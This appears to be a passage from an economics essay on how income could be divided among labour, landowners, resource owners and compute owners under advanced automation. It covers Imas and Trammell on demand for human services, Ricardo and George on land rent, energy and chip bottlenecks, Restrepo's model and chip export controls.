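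Food, by contrast, takes a smaller share of people's income than it used to, because farms produce far more and people can eat only so much. Imas notes that about 40 percent of American workers were in farming in 1900, compared with less than 2 percent today.

Imas puts more weight on a second mechanism, the income effect, in which people change what they buy as they get richer, even if prices stay the same. Trammell's example also shows this effect. With K at 5 and an average budget of 1, a unit of machine-made goods costs about 0.1 and a unit of human services about 0.5. At those prices, someone with a budget below 0.38 buys only machine-made goods. The average person spends about half their budget on human services, and the very rich spend close to five sixths.

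Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, compared the effects of rising incomes and changing prices using data from 39 countries since the Second World War. They extended the constant-elasticity formula by letting each good's weight change as people get richer. In their model, rising incomes account for over 73 percent of the predicted movement of workers between agriculture, manufacturing and services, and changing prices account for the rest. Household surveys from the United States and India gave similar estimates of how spending changes with income, and the shift in spending showed no sign of levelling off among richer households.

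The sectors in that study are very broad. Services include telephone networks and banking as well as nursing, so the results show that richer people buy more services, but not that they want humans to provide them.

*The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (Hubmer, 2023) provides more direct evidence on labour. Hubmer calculated how much of a product's price pays for labour, including labour at all its suppliers, and matched the results with a survey of American households. Richer households spend a larger fraction of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services. On its own, this effect would cause growth to raise labour's share of income.

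However, labour's share in the United States was roughly stable until about 1980 and then fell. Hubmer attributes the fall to cheaper equipment. A 2018 draft of the same paper shows that the price of equipment relative to consumer goods fell by about 3 percent a year before 1982 and about 6 percent a year afterwards. The income effect offset the replacement of workers by machines until the early 1980s, but was too weak to do so afterwards.

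This account requires an elasticity of substitution between machines and labour above 1, while Trammell and Korinek put it at no more than 1. The estimates may differ partly because Hubmer's also captures firms switching to suppliers that use less labour. Economists also disagree about what caused the recent fall in labour's share. In Casey and Horii's model (*A Generalized Uzawa Growth Theorem*, 2023), changes in the price of investment goods explain the share's movements from 1960 to 2000 but not the later decline.

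Even Hubmer's household data do not show that people want human involvement for its own sake. A rich family may pay for a lot of legal advice because machines could not do the work. The same problem affects the 2022 survey figures that Imas cites, in which the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, with much larger ratios for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Some of this spending is for human company, but some is for meals and lessons that only people could provide at the time.

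Imas predicts that labour's overall share will remain substantial, not that it will rise. The relational sector can grow while that share falls, because the share is an average across sectors, weighted by their size. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) calculates this average for an economy with a market sector and a more labour-intensive public sector. Automation within a sector lowers the average, while a shift of spending towards the labour-intensive sector raises it.

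Suppose 30 percent of spending goes to relational services, where labour receives 80 percent of income, and the rest goes to a sector where labour receives 50 percent. Labour's overall share of income is 59 percent. Now suppose relational services grow to 60 percent of spending, while automation cuts labour's share of income to 60 percent in those services and 10 percent in the other sector. Labour's overall share falls to 40 percent, even though the share of spending on relational services has doubled.

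### Why new goods matter

Trammell takes the argument for human services seriously but expects labour's share to approach zero in the long run. The calculation above assumes that machine-made goods can never add more than 10 points of well-being, but Trammell thinks inventors will keep raising this limit.

The Forethought essay uses a hypothetical to illustrate how new goods can keep songs' share of spending small. Economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 see people producing horses, cheese and yurts, and a few people singing for a living. They could reason that people will eventually have enough of these goods, while a song will always need a singer, so almost all spending must one day go to songs. A thousand years later, songs still account for almost none of it, because people now buy cars, smartphones and many other things that no number of horses could replace.

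Only some new products have this effect. In an earlier talk, *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell gives the example of a loaf of bread twice the usual size, which doesn't raise the ceiling because anyone could already have bought two loaves. A smartphone does raise it, because someone who could buy only horses might be worse off than a phone owner no matter how many horses they had.

Trammell's example lets us work out how many new goods it takes to keep labour's share down. Suppose K grows from 1 to 10 while inventors add new kinds of machine-made goods. Each can add up to 10 points, like the first, and people divide K equally among them.

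| Kinds of machine-made goods when K = 10 | Share of spending on human services |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 3 | 9% |
| 10 | 1% |

Three kinds are enough to keep the share at its original 9 percent, or about eighteen if K grows a hundredfold. New kinds can therefore appear much more slowly than output grows and still prevent human services from dominating the economy. New kinds of human services would help labour less, because they would all use the same working hours. If there are ten kinds of machine-made goods and each new service can add at most 1 point, labour's share would stay below 3 percent however many new services appeared.

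Trammell's other main example is Coca-Cola. If 7Up had been the only other soda and its supply had grown without limit, people would have had more than enough of it, and Coke's share of spending on soda would eventually have risen. Instead, other companies developed many new drinks, and Coca-Cola Original's share of American soda sales fell from over 50 percent in 1940 to under 20 percent today. It fell even though Coke's maker could limit production to the most profitable quantity, while workers as a whole have no such control over the supply of labour.

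The comparison supports Trammell only if people can replace human company as readily as they replace a soft drink. Trammell concedes that they may not be able to, since people spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch computer programs, even though the programs play better. But customers also pay extra for champagne from Champagne, and other drinks have still taken most of the market.

A plentiful good can also gain a larger share of the economy when people find new uses for it. Oil was once mainly lamp fuel. As production grew about a thousandfold, people began using it in cars, aircraft and plastics, and its share rose. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models a similar process for machines. If tasks are hard to substitute for one another and machines can do only some of them, better machines reduce capital's share, which is known as the Baumol effect. But the spread of automation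 to the remaining tasks outweighs this effect, and capital's share approaches 100 percent.

Hubmer's model has a fixed list of 362 goods, but each entry covers many products, and newer products that need less labour keep replacing older ones. Trammell interprets Hubmer's results to mean that labour's share fell because inventors found new uses for machines faster than rising incomes shifted spending towards labour-intensive goods.

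### Other things that stay scarce

Human services also have to compete with everything else that growth cannot multiply, or cannot multiply quickly. The Forethought essay lists six groups of such goods:

- natural resources that go into production
- natural resources that people enjoy directly, such as beaches
- historical artefacts
- fast transport routes, such as restricted road lanes or cleared flight paths for private jets
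- goods that one seller controls through a patent, a copyright, a trade secret or a natural monopoly
- new inventions that nobody can mass-produce yet

Even if people have all the machine-made goods they want, they could spend their money on any good in fixed supply. Suppose Trammell's example also included beaches, in the same fixed quantity as human services and equally valuable to people. At K = 10, beaches and human services would each receive about half of all spending, so labour's share would be about 50 percent instead of 99. With several more goods of this kind, it could be quite small.

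None of the goods on the list is now close to dominating the economy. Mining accounts for 1.2 percent of American GDP, though that figure leaves out most income from land, which is much larger. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 percent, and wages in that sector are below 0.6 percent of GDP.

Unlike the rest, goods in the last two groups are scarce only temporarily. Once a drug patent expires, other companies can produce as much of the drug as people want. New inventions are expensive only until factories can make enough of them. Faster growth may bring a steady supply of new patents and inventions, so these groups could keep a large share of income even though no single good stays scarce for long. The owners of beaches and old paintings, by contrast, can keep collecting scarcity rent from the same property indefinitely.

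Trammell also thinks some machine-made goods could keep their share of spending without being scarce, including the contest goods discussed earlier. Enjoying a human service takes time that people could spend on something better, and rich people may compete for status by owning productive assets rather than hiring staff. A few owners who always wanted more capital could be enough to push labour's share towards zero.

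### What Imas and Trammell still disagree about

In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell objected to using the spending of today's rich as a guide to what everyone will buy once they are richer. The rich have long spent more than the poor on things valued for the human touch. Yet people still spend almost nothing on human performers, even though incomes have risen enormously since the Middle Ages. Today's middle class may even spend a smaller share of its budget on the human touch than the medieval rich did, despite being richer in most respects. Future buyers could likewise spend a smaller share on it than today's billionaires do, if machines offer them goods that those billionaires cannot get.

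The same objection applies to Comin and colleagues' results. Since the 1950s, people have gained higher incomes and new products at the same time. The shift towards services in that period does not show what people would buy if their incomes rose a hundredfold and machines supplied thousands of new products.

Imas mainly responds that performers are the wrong comparison. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed the two economists in June 2026, Imas gave the example of a doctor, who now spends much of the day on insurance forms and calls to drug companies. Machines could take over all of that work, leaving the doctor to explain a diagnosis and comfort the patient. If patients would pay extra for a human to do this part, the job belongs to the relational sector, although few people would think of it as a performance. Imas says such sectors already employ nearly 50 million people in the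 United States.

Imas also draws a different lesson from the decline of craftsmen. Factory-made shirts replaced handmade ones when most households were poor and mainly needed something to wear. Once shirts cost almost nothing, buyers may again care who made them. Today's rich still pay for human service despite having plenty of machine-made alternatives, which the medieval rich mostly lacked. This somewhat supports Imas's view.

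Labour has long kept a large share of income, but this may be because production could not do without people, not because customers wanted a human involved. Trammell pointed out in the interview that nothing is yet made entirely without human labour, if we count the work of suppliers. Even in American computers and electronics, capital receives only about half of the income along the whole supply chain. Struck and Velic (2019) suggest that production still needs workers because people want more sophisticated goods as they get richer, and automating those goods takes high-quality machines, which remain scarce. This scarcity would no longer protect workers if machines could make such machines without human help.

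By the time of the interview, Imas and Trammell agreed on more than their essays suggest. Imas accepted that labour's share would go to zero if new machine-made goods arrived fast enough and human services did not keep up. Trammell still expected this outcome but said it "could go either way". Neither treats a fall in labour's share as proof that wages will fall. They disagree about how much of today's service work people would still want from a human if a machine could do it equally well. They also disagree about whether new machine-made goods will draw spending away from that work faster than rising incomes draw spending towards it.

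Imas would like researchers to find out how much more people would pay to have a human do each part of a job, but says nobody has collected such data on a large scale. The data would help more with the first of these questions than with the second because, as Patel remarked, many of the goods that machines might make do not exist yet, so nobody can measure demand for them.

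## Land and natural resources

If machines take over most work, some of the income that workers lose could go to landowners. People need land for houses, farms, mines and factories, and nobody can make much more of it. Nineteenth-century economists expected landowners to collect a growing share of what society produces, but that share shrank, largely because people found ways to produce more with less land. Machines that build more machines could eventually make land scarce again.

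### What Ricardo and George predicted

In *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), the British economist David Ricardo defined rent as what a tenant pays for the natural powers of the soil, excluding any payment for barns, drains and fences. In his example, the same labour and equipment produce 100 quarters of corn on the best land, 90 on the next best and 80 on the third (a quarter is an old measure of grain). While the best land is plentiful, nobody pays rent. Once population growth forces some farmers onto the second grade, a farmer keeps 90 quarters either by working that land rent-free or by paying 10 quarters for the best land, so owners of the best land can charge 10. When farmers move onto the third grade, rent rises to 20 on the best land and 10 on the second, without any work by the landowners.

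Ricardo did not think growth always raises rent. Suppose four equal investments in farmland yield 100, 90, 80 and 70 quarters of grain. Rent is the yield above that of the least productive investment, so total rent is 30 + 20 + 10, or 60. A better farming method then adds 25 quarters to each yield. The three most productive investments can now feed the same population, and total rent falls to 30. Ricardo expected rents to recover only after the population had grown again.

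The American writer Henry George was more pessimistic. In *Progress and Poverty* (1879), he argued that every gain in productive power raises the price workers must pay for access to land, so landowners collect all the benefits. In the chapter *The Effect of Improvements in the Arts Upon the Distribution of Wealth*, he set out to show that better production methods raise rent even if the population stays the same. His claim was about workers' share of output, not the amount they receive, as a passage on Wealth and Want, a website on George's ideas, makes clear.

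In another passage on Wealth and Want, George asks what would happen if inventions removed all need for labour. He answers that landowners could take everything the land can produce, and everyone else would starve or live on the landowners' charity.

### How land became less important in Britain

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated how much English production depended on land between 1250 and 1870. The simplest version of their method uses a formula for the real wage:

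W = (1 − a) · A · (Z/L)^a

Here A is productivity, Z is the fixed quantity of land, L is the number of workers, and a is land's weight in production. If a is large, wages fall steeply as more workers share the land.

The plagues that began with the Black Death in 1348 make it possible to measure the weight *a*. England's population fell by half between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose substantially. Wages fell as the population recovered, and by 1630 both wages and population were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. Productivity had therefore hardly changed, and the movements in wages show the effect of changes in land per worker. From the changes between 1340 and 1360, Bouscasse and colleagues calculate a weight of 0.70. Their fuller model, which includes capital, gives 0.54 for the period before 1760.

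Bouscasse and colleagues also use data on rents for the years after 1760. Population and the capital stock grew very fast, but rents rose only modestly. If land's weight had stayed the same, rents would have risen in step with output. They infer that the weight fell to 0.29 by 1860, and they estimate that rents fell by about two thirds relative to the total wage bill.

Land's weight equals its income share only if the elasticity of substitution between land and labour is 1. Bouscasse and colleagues calculate that with an elasticity of 0.66, a weight of 0.70 would mean an income share of 46 percent. The size of landowners' share is therefore less certain than its decline.

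The main cause of the decline was coal. In 1560, people in England and Wales got almost 90 percent of their energy from food, animal feed and firewood, all of which take a lot of land to grow. Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce these estimates by the historian E. A. Wrigley:

| Energy use in England and Wales (petajoules a year) | 1560 | 1700 | 1800 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, people and firewood | 57.5 | 82.6 | 94.6 | 120.1 |
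| Wind and water | 0.8 | 2.4 | 13.8 | 26.1 |
| Coal | 6.9 | 84.0 | 408.7 | 1,689.1 |

An acre of managed woodland yields very roughly two tonnes of dry wood a year, which contains about 36 gigajoules of energy. At that rate, replacing the coal burned in 1850 would have taken 47 million acres of woodland, more than the 37 million acres that England and Wales cover together.

Much of the faster growth of the Industrial Revolution came from the switch away from land. Bouscasse and colleagues need productivity growth of 16 percent a decade to explain the data after 1810 if they hold land's weight in production constant, but only 5 percent if they let it fall. They acknowledge that one could also call the switch a form of productivity growth.

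British landowners collected more rent, but their share of income fell for a century before George published *Progress and Poverty*. Ricardo's point about better methods fits this history well. But he also expected population growth to restore rents, and landowners' share fell even though the population grew very quickly.

### How much natural resources earn today

Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, estimate that natural resources account for less than 5 percent of global income, and recently about 3 percent. Their estimate covers fossil fuels, minerals, timber, cropland and pasture. The share has shown no trend since 1970, although the world's population has doubled and the stock of machines and buildings has grown faster still.

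Coal and other fossil fuels are only part of the reason this share is so small. Farmers also get far more from each acre. American farmers harvested fewer than 30 bushels of maize per acre in the early twentieth century and now harvest about 180. People also spend a smaller share of their income on food than they used to.

When natural resources earn only a small share of income, owning them brings limited gains. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay with Patel, Trammell points out that even if the poorest countries owned all the world's natural resources, they would probably not receive more than 5 percent of global income from them for a long time. In practice, foreigners own many of the resources in those countries, including about half of South Africa's.

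Labour and machines multiplied much faster than resource use, yet the shares stayed the same. Eden and Kuruc conclude from this that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily other inputs can replace natural resources, is about 1. To test this, they calculate that if resources halved relative to labour and machines, the resource share would reach 30 percent only if the elasticity were about 0.21 or lower.

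That is reassuring for the changes in population that Eden and Kuruc study, but they warn against relying on their estimate far outside historical experience. Full automation could take the economy there. Starting from a share of 3 percent, their formula gives these results for larger changes:

| Growth of labour and machines relative to resources | Resource share reaches 30% if the elasticity is no higher than |
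|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.21 |
| 10-fold | 0.47 |
| 100-fold | 0.64 |
| 1,000-fold | 0.72 |

With an elasticity of 0.7, for example, a doubling would raise the share only from 3 to 4 percent, but a thousandfold increase would raise it to 37 percent. Fifty years of data might not reveal the smaller change, because swings in fossil fuel values move the share from year to year. The flat trend since 1970 is therefore weak evidence of what the share would be in an economy with a thousand times as many machines.

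### Acreage and location

Eden and Kuruc's figure leaves out urban land. In a city, home buyers pay mostly for the building and for being near other people. Trammell and Patel note that the median American house costs about $411,000, which would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

Ricardo's reasoning also applies to location. Suppose a worker values time at 30 dollars an hour, and a flat near the office saves two hours of commuting on each of 230 working days a year. The worker would pay up to 13,800 dollars a year more for that flat than for an identical one at the edge of the city. The landlord can charge this because space for flats near the office is limited.

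Location seems to have become more valuable during the past century, while farmland became less important. In *No Price Like Home* (2017), Katharina Knoll, Moritz Schularick and Thomas Steger collected house prices in 14 advanced economies since 1870. Adjusted for inflation, prices were about the same in the middle of the twentieth century as in the late nineteenth, and then rose strongly. Higher land prices account for about 80 percent of the increase since the Second World War. Prices were probably stable earlier partly because railways and cars kept bringing more land within reach of city jobs. Better transport can increase the supply of well-located land without adding to the total amount of land.

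The economist Matthew Rognlie found in 2015 that capital's share of income, net of depreciation, had risen in large rich economies since 1948, and that housing accounted for the entire long-run increase. This gives some support to George, although housing income includes the return on buildings as well as land. Trammell and Patel use related work by Rognlie against Thomas Piketty's argument that capital's share rises as the rich accumulate wealth. After excluding housing and correcting for depreciation and prices, Rognlie found that the capital stock and capital's share moved in opposite directions in twentieth-century Britain and France.

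Trammell and Patel expect nearness to other people to matter less and less for the value of property. If a machine does the worker's job, the flat near the office loses its extra value of 13,800 dollars a year. A self-driving car would reduce that extra value to 4,600 dollars a year if the worker could sleep or read on the way, so that an hour of travel cost the equivalent of 10 dollars instead of 30.

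But people also live in cities to be near friends, schools and theatres, and they might care about these more if they had more free time. If Imas is right that customers will keep paying for human company, many of the people who provide it will need to live near their customers. Trammell and Patel themselves mention that the land under business parks could become more valuable. City land overall could therefore gain or lose value, but land that people want only because it is close to an office would probably lose value.

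Losses of this kind would fall heavily on people with little other wealth. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate. Trammell and Patel expect the very rich to bid for the most beautiful beaches, but not for ordinary family houses around Kansas City, which are also of little use for making computers or robots.

### How machines could make land scarce again

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) distinguishes economic eras by which inputs can multiply. Before the Industrial Revolution, people multiplied but land did not, so the population grew until most workers earned just enough to survive. Then machines began to multiply much faster than people. Labour became the scarce input, and wages in advanced countries rose about twentyfold along with output. If machines can do all human work, labour will no longer be scarce, and the remaining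 limits will be things that nobody can reproduce, such as land, energy and raw materials.

Machines would then be in the position that people were in before the Industrial Revolution. If solar farms on Ricardo's three grades of land produce 100, 90 and 80 units a year, and the panels and robots on each plot cost 80 units a year, investors will keep building until they have covered all three grades. On the third, the output only just covers the cost of the machines. On the better plots, investors will bid up the rent until landowners receive the extra 20 and 10 units.

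Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz analysed this possibility in 2019. In Trammell and Korinek's summary of the argument, landowners' share of income rises towards 100 percent, even under full automation, if the elasticity of substitution is below 1.

Workers could lose from this even if robots are only as good as they are. The English wage formula still applies if L counts both robots and workers, so adding robots lowers wages as population growth did in medieval England. With land's weight at 0.05, a tenfold increase in L lowers wages by 11 percent, which a 12 percent rise in productivity would offset. With the pre-industrial weight of 0.54, wages would fall by 71 percent.

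Trammell and Patel expect the resource share to approach 100 percent once solar panels and robot factories fill the world, but think it may stay low for a long time before then. Trammell and Korinek give two reasons to think natural resources will not stop growth soon. Humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. The rare-earth metals in electronics exist in low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so with enough energy people can keep extracting them.

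How long these reserves would last depends on the growth rate. If energy use grew by 2 percent a year, it would match all the sunlight at the surface in about 430 years. That would take 47 years at 20 percent growth, and a little over 12 years if energy use doubled every year. Competition for sites would begin earlier. Solar panels that convert a fifth of the sunlight on a tenth of the Earth's surface would supply roughly 100 times as much energy as people use now, and energy use growing by 20 percent a year would reach that level in 25 years. But energy use may grow more slowly than output if machines become more efficient or people buy things that take little energy to make.

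### Substitutes, the sea and space

As a resource gets more expensive, people find ways to use less of it. Korinek gives the example of skyscrapers, which fit more floor space on the same land. Eden and Kuruc discuss research by John Hassler and colleagues on fossil fuels, which other inputs cannot easily replace in the short run. Higher prices lead inventors to look for ways to save fuel, which over decades can keep fuel's share of income from rising. Automated researchers might find such improvements faster than people, but the number of machines would also grow faster.

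Machines could also move to places where hardly anyone lives or works now. Oceans cover about 71 percent of the planet, so if machines could use the sea as easily as land, the usable surface would be about 3.4 times as large. At 20 percent annual growth, demand for space would fill the added area in about seven years.

Space offers far more room for growth than Earth, since the sun gives off billions of times as much light as reaches the ground here. But if energy use kept growing at 20 percent a year, people would go from using all the sunlight that reaches the ground to using the sun's entire output in about 120 years. Expansion to other stars could not keep up with such growth indefinitely, because nothing travels faster than light. The volume of space within reach after t years grows at most in proportion to t³, so its yearly growth rate is at most about 3/t, or 3 percent after 100 years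 and 0.3 percent after 1,000.

The first claims in space may still be worth a lot, because some places are much better than others. Near the Moon's south pole, a few ridges get sunlight for most of the year and lie close to craters that contain ice. Like Ricardo's best land, they would earn rent once people had to use worse sites. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, but a 2015 American law lets US companies own the materials they extract, such as ice. A company's equipment may also keep others from using a site that the company cannot own.

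A rule that gives a site to whoever arrives first can waste most of the site's value. Suppose an asteroid will be worth 100 to its owner in ten years, when mining becomes possible. An expedition to claim it costs 90 today and 10 less each year until the cost reaches 10. A company with an exclusive right to the asteroid would wait eight years, pay 10 and gain 90. Without that right, a company that waits may lose the asteroid to a rival, so one pays 90 now and gains only 10. Auctioning the right could save the 80 wasted in the race.

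A head start can also determine how much each side gets. Suppose two fleets of machines double every year and claim territory in proportion to their size. If one starts a year earlier, it will always be twice as large as the other and end up with two thirds of the territory. With a three-year lead, it would get eight ninths. Both sides would own more than before, but if either cares mainly about its share, it has a strong reason to start first or to delay the other. They could avoid the race by agreeing on a division in advance, if each could trust the other to keep to it.

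### What a tax on land could raise

George's remedy was to tax the value of land, excluding buildings and other improvements. A tax on machines discourages people from building them or leads people to build them abroad. Land cannot be moved, and apart from small areas reclaimed from the sea, its quantity does not depend on what owners earn from it.

Ricardo's example shows why landowners would bear the tax. Suppose the best land earns a rent of 20 quarters and the government takes 15. The owner cannot raise the rent to 35 to recover the tax, because the tenant could farm third-grade land without paying rent. The owner is better off keeping 5 quarters than leaving the land empty, so the same farms produce as much corn as before.

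Much of the loss from a land tax falls on whoever owns the land when the government introduces it. If a plot earns 5,000 dollars a year and investors want a 5 percent return, it sells for 100,000 dollars. With a permanent tax of 4,000 dollars a year, it sells for 20,000 dollars. Later buyers pay the tax but pay less for the plot. Current owners, including people who spent their savings on a house, therefore have good reason to oppose the tax.

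It can also be hard to tell what the land alone is worth. As Trammell and Patel point out, farmland is not priced separately from its irrigation system. If the government taxes irrigation systems by mistake, farmers will build fewer of them.

Even with perfect assessments, the tax would not raise very much revenue. If the tax exceeds the rent, nobody wants to own the land, so revenue cannot be higher than landowners' share of income. If that share is 5 percent, a tax on natural resources could raise at most 5 percent of GDP, while governments in rich countries now collect about a third. In the extreme scenario for 2030 discussed earlier, compensating workers in cognitive occupations would alone take about 9 percent of GDP.

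Including urban land raises the limit. Governments can currently tax urban land heavily because a city's residents cannot easily all move elsewhere together. Trammell and Patel expect the limit to fall back to about 5 percent if capital becomes perfectly mobile.

If land's share later rises towards 100 percent, a land tax could pay for nearly everything a government does. But workers may lose their wages decades before land becomes that scarce, and until then most of the money to support them would have to come from other taxes.

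## Compute and energy

If workers lose their wages long before land becomes scarce, most of that income will go in the meantime to the owners of the machines that replace them. Those machines need electricity and compute, the capacity of chips to carry out calculations. When one user is using some of either, others can't use it at the same time, but more capacity can be built, so how fiercely people compete for these resources depends on how long it takes to build more.

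Suppose chipmakers can deliver 100 chips this year and two companies want 80 each. Every extra chip for one company means one fewer for the other. If output doubles within two years, both can have their 80, so a company that got only 20 at first waits up to two years for the other 60. That delay may be tolerable if the company wants the chips to search for new drugs, but it could lose the market if it is racing a competitor to sign up customers who will rarely switch later.

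### What holds up supply in 2026

The International Energy Agency, or IEA (2026), which advises governments on energy, estimates how long it takes to add the main things a data centre needs:

| What a data centre needs | Time to get more of it |
|---|---|
| Chips from a new factory | About 2 years |
| Transformers | 2 to 3 years |
| Gas turbines | About 5 years |
| Connection to the grid | As long as 5 to 10 years in many places |

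A company needs all of these resources at once, so chips are worth little without a power line. Among chips, the tightest shortage is in high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips use in large amounts. Making it takes three times as much factory capacity as making the same amount of ordinary memory. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. Manufacturers are building new factories, but the IEA expects the shortage to last at least until late 2027. Until then, owners of existing factories collect a scarcity rent, like the owners of the best land in Ricardo's theory, but new factories will eventually end it.

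Grid connections are harder to speed up because they need permits and new lines as well as equipment. In Texas, large users, most of them data centres, were waiting to connect 63 gigawatts in December 2024 and over 230 gigawatts in January 2026. The state's record peak demand is 85 gigawatts. Developers will not build all of these projects. They have reason to apply for more than they need, because a place in the queue can cost little compared with what an early connection is worth.

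Grid operators can discourage this by charging for requested capacity. In 2025, Ohio's regulator made new data centres served by the utility AEP pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they ask for, whether they use it or not. Requests fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. In the Canadian province of Alberta, where requests exceeded peak demand, the grid operator instead set a temporary limit of 1.2 gigawatts on new connections.

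Some American developers are avoiding the queue for grid connections by building their own gas-fired power plants. The IEA calculates that these plants need 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data centre uses, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in demand. There is also a queue for the gas turbines they need.

The opinion piece *AI doesn't end scarcity. It relocates it* (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026) argues that the profits from cheap AI output will go to whoever controls the bottlenecks. That fits what has happened to memory prices. But high profits attract investment, so a bottleneck should not stay profitable for long if other companies can supply the same thing.

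### How supply is responding

The capacity of the most advanced AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The largest technology companies invested over 400 billion dollars in 2025, mostly in data centres, and the IEA expected them to invest 75 percent more in 2026. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 percent in 2025.

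Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, about 1.5 percent of the world's total, and the IEA projects that they will use 950 in 2030. In that projection, electricity use by AI data centres roughly triples. Their computing capacity should grow faster, because leading AI chips do 30 to 40 percent more calculations per unit of energy each year. If the average chip in use improves at that rate, AI data centres will have 11 to 16 times as much computing capacity in 2030 as in 2025.

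The IEA expects the physical constraints to start easing after 2030, but that depends on demand as well as supply. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, can use hundreds of times as much energy per request as a simple text answer, and nobody has to wait while they work. If companies find profitable work for every new chip, chips could stay expensive even as their number doubles every year or two.

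### Whether households pay more for electricity

New demand can lower electricity bills as well as raise them. Suppose a utility spends 500 million dollars a year on power plants and lines and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so it has to charge 5 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover these costs. A data centre then buys another 2.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If the existing equipment can supply this, the charge falls to 4 cents. If the utility has to spend another 200 million dollars a year on equipment, the charge rises to 5.6 cents, unless the regulator makes the data centre pay for the new equipment.

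In a set of IEA slides, *Key questions on energy and AI*, Kauf (2026) compared changes in electricity demand and inflation-adjusted prices between 2019 and 2024 across American states, EU countries and parts of Asia. Prices did not necessarily rise where demand grew. This is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison covers every source of new demand and ends before most of today's AI data centres opened. It also uses average prices, which can hide an increase for households if large customers are charged less.

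The evidence of higher costs is stronger in the area served by PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 American states from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants for being available when demand peaks. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for 2024–25 to about $270 for 2025–26. PJM's independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres added $9.3 billion to the cost of the 2025–26 auction. That is about $140 for each of the region's 67 million people, although businesses pay part of it.

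Households across the region share this cost, even those hundreds of miles from a data centre. It affects poor households most because they spend a larger part of their income on electricity. Much of the money goes to the owners of power plants that were already running, because the auction pays old and new plants alike. So for now, some people in PJM are losing from the growth of AI while others gain. New plants could reverse that within a decade, and regulators could do it sooner by charging data centres more.

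### Restrepo's result

In *We Won’t be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo works out who would receive income if compute kept growing after machines had learned to do all work. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or crafts, which does not.

Suppose machines do all the bottleneck work except moving goods. As factories turn out more and more, a fixed number of human drivers becomes a worse and worse obstacle, and the price of transport rises until it pays to use compute for driving too. The same happens with every other bottleneck. If all work is of this type, output becomes

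Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the amount of compute, H is the compute it would take to replace all human workers, and A is what a unit of compute produces. This is the earlier formula for machines that replace workers perfectly, with both now measured in compute. Labour's income share is H/(Q + H).

If H is 100 and Q grows from 100 to 9,900, output becomes 50 times as large and labour's share falls from 50 percent to 1 percent, while workers' total pay again stays the same. From then on, output grows almost exactly as fast as compute. Some people may keep supplementary jobs that machines never take over, but their pay can't rise above the cost of the compute that would replace them.

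If machines also do research in Restrepo's model, output grows faster than compute, at 1 + 1/β times its rate, where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If compute grows by 20 percent a year and β is 2, output grows by 30 percent. Output growth speeds up without limit only if the growth of compute does too. But Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, which leaves out the possibility that a richer economy builds chips faster. This feedback drives the acceleration in many of the models that Trammell and Korinek review.

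Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AI, because they could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. But the zone would have to outbid AI operators for land and energy. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if such inputs are scarce, though AI might also help expand their supply.

Even if nearly all income goes to the owners of compute, they cannot spend all of it on themselves, because chips need replacing. If a chip costs 120 dollars and earns 30 dollars a year for five years, 24 dollars of each year's earnings go towards replacing it. Competition between investors would tend to reduce the remaining 6 dollars. The owners would still hold almost everything that produces income, which is why Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating compute as a public resource whose returns everyone shares.

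### More compute and more compute than a rival

In Restrepo's model, people want compute for what it produces, so more is better no matter who else has it. If one country's chips find a cancer drug, even its rivals can make it, because the formula is nonrival. But when two countries try to break into each other's networks, the result depends largely on which has more compute. That lead is a positional good, so doubling both sides' chips does not change who has it.

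The distinction also affects what better software can do. The IEA cites research finding that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models has halved about every eight months. Over five years, that would cut the compute by a factor of about 180. A hospital could then read scans almost for free, but a country that wants better hacking tools than its rival gains no advantage if the rival has the same software.

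The same chips can serve medicine or security, so a government that worries about its lead may try to hold back chips that its rival would have used for medicine. Suppose country A has 60 units of compute and B has 40. Each unit in either country gives both countries 1 point of benefit from new discoveries. Each percentage point of the world's compute also gives the country that holds it k points of security. If A cuts B's compute to 20, both countries lose 20 points from missed discoveries, but A's share rises from 60 to 75 percent, which gives A 15k points of security. A therefore gains overall if k is greater than 4/3. B loses 20 + 15k points, so the two countries together lose 40 points even when A gains.

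### Export controls

In October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. A few weeks earlier, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough in certain technologies, and that the country should keep "as large of a lead as possible". This goal concerns relative compute, so the United States and China cannot both achieve it.

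Because chips can be made elsewhere, export controls can delay a rival more easily than they can stop it. China can build its own chip industry, and the controls give its companies a guaranteed market at home. The delay is longest for the parts of the supply chain that are hardest to copy. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and it took decades to develop them. A delay of several years could be decisive if AI soon gives whoever is ahead a lasting military advantage. Otherwise, the main effects are lost sales and duplicate factories.

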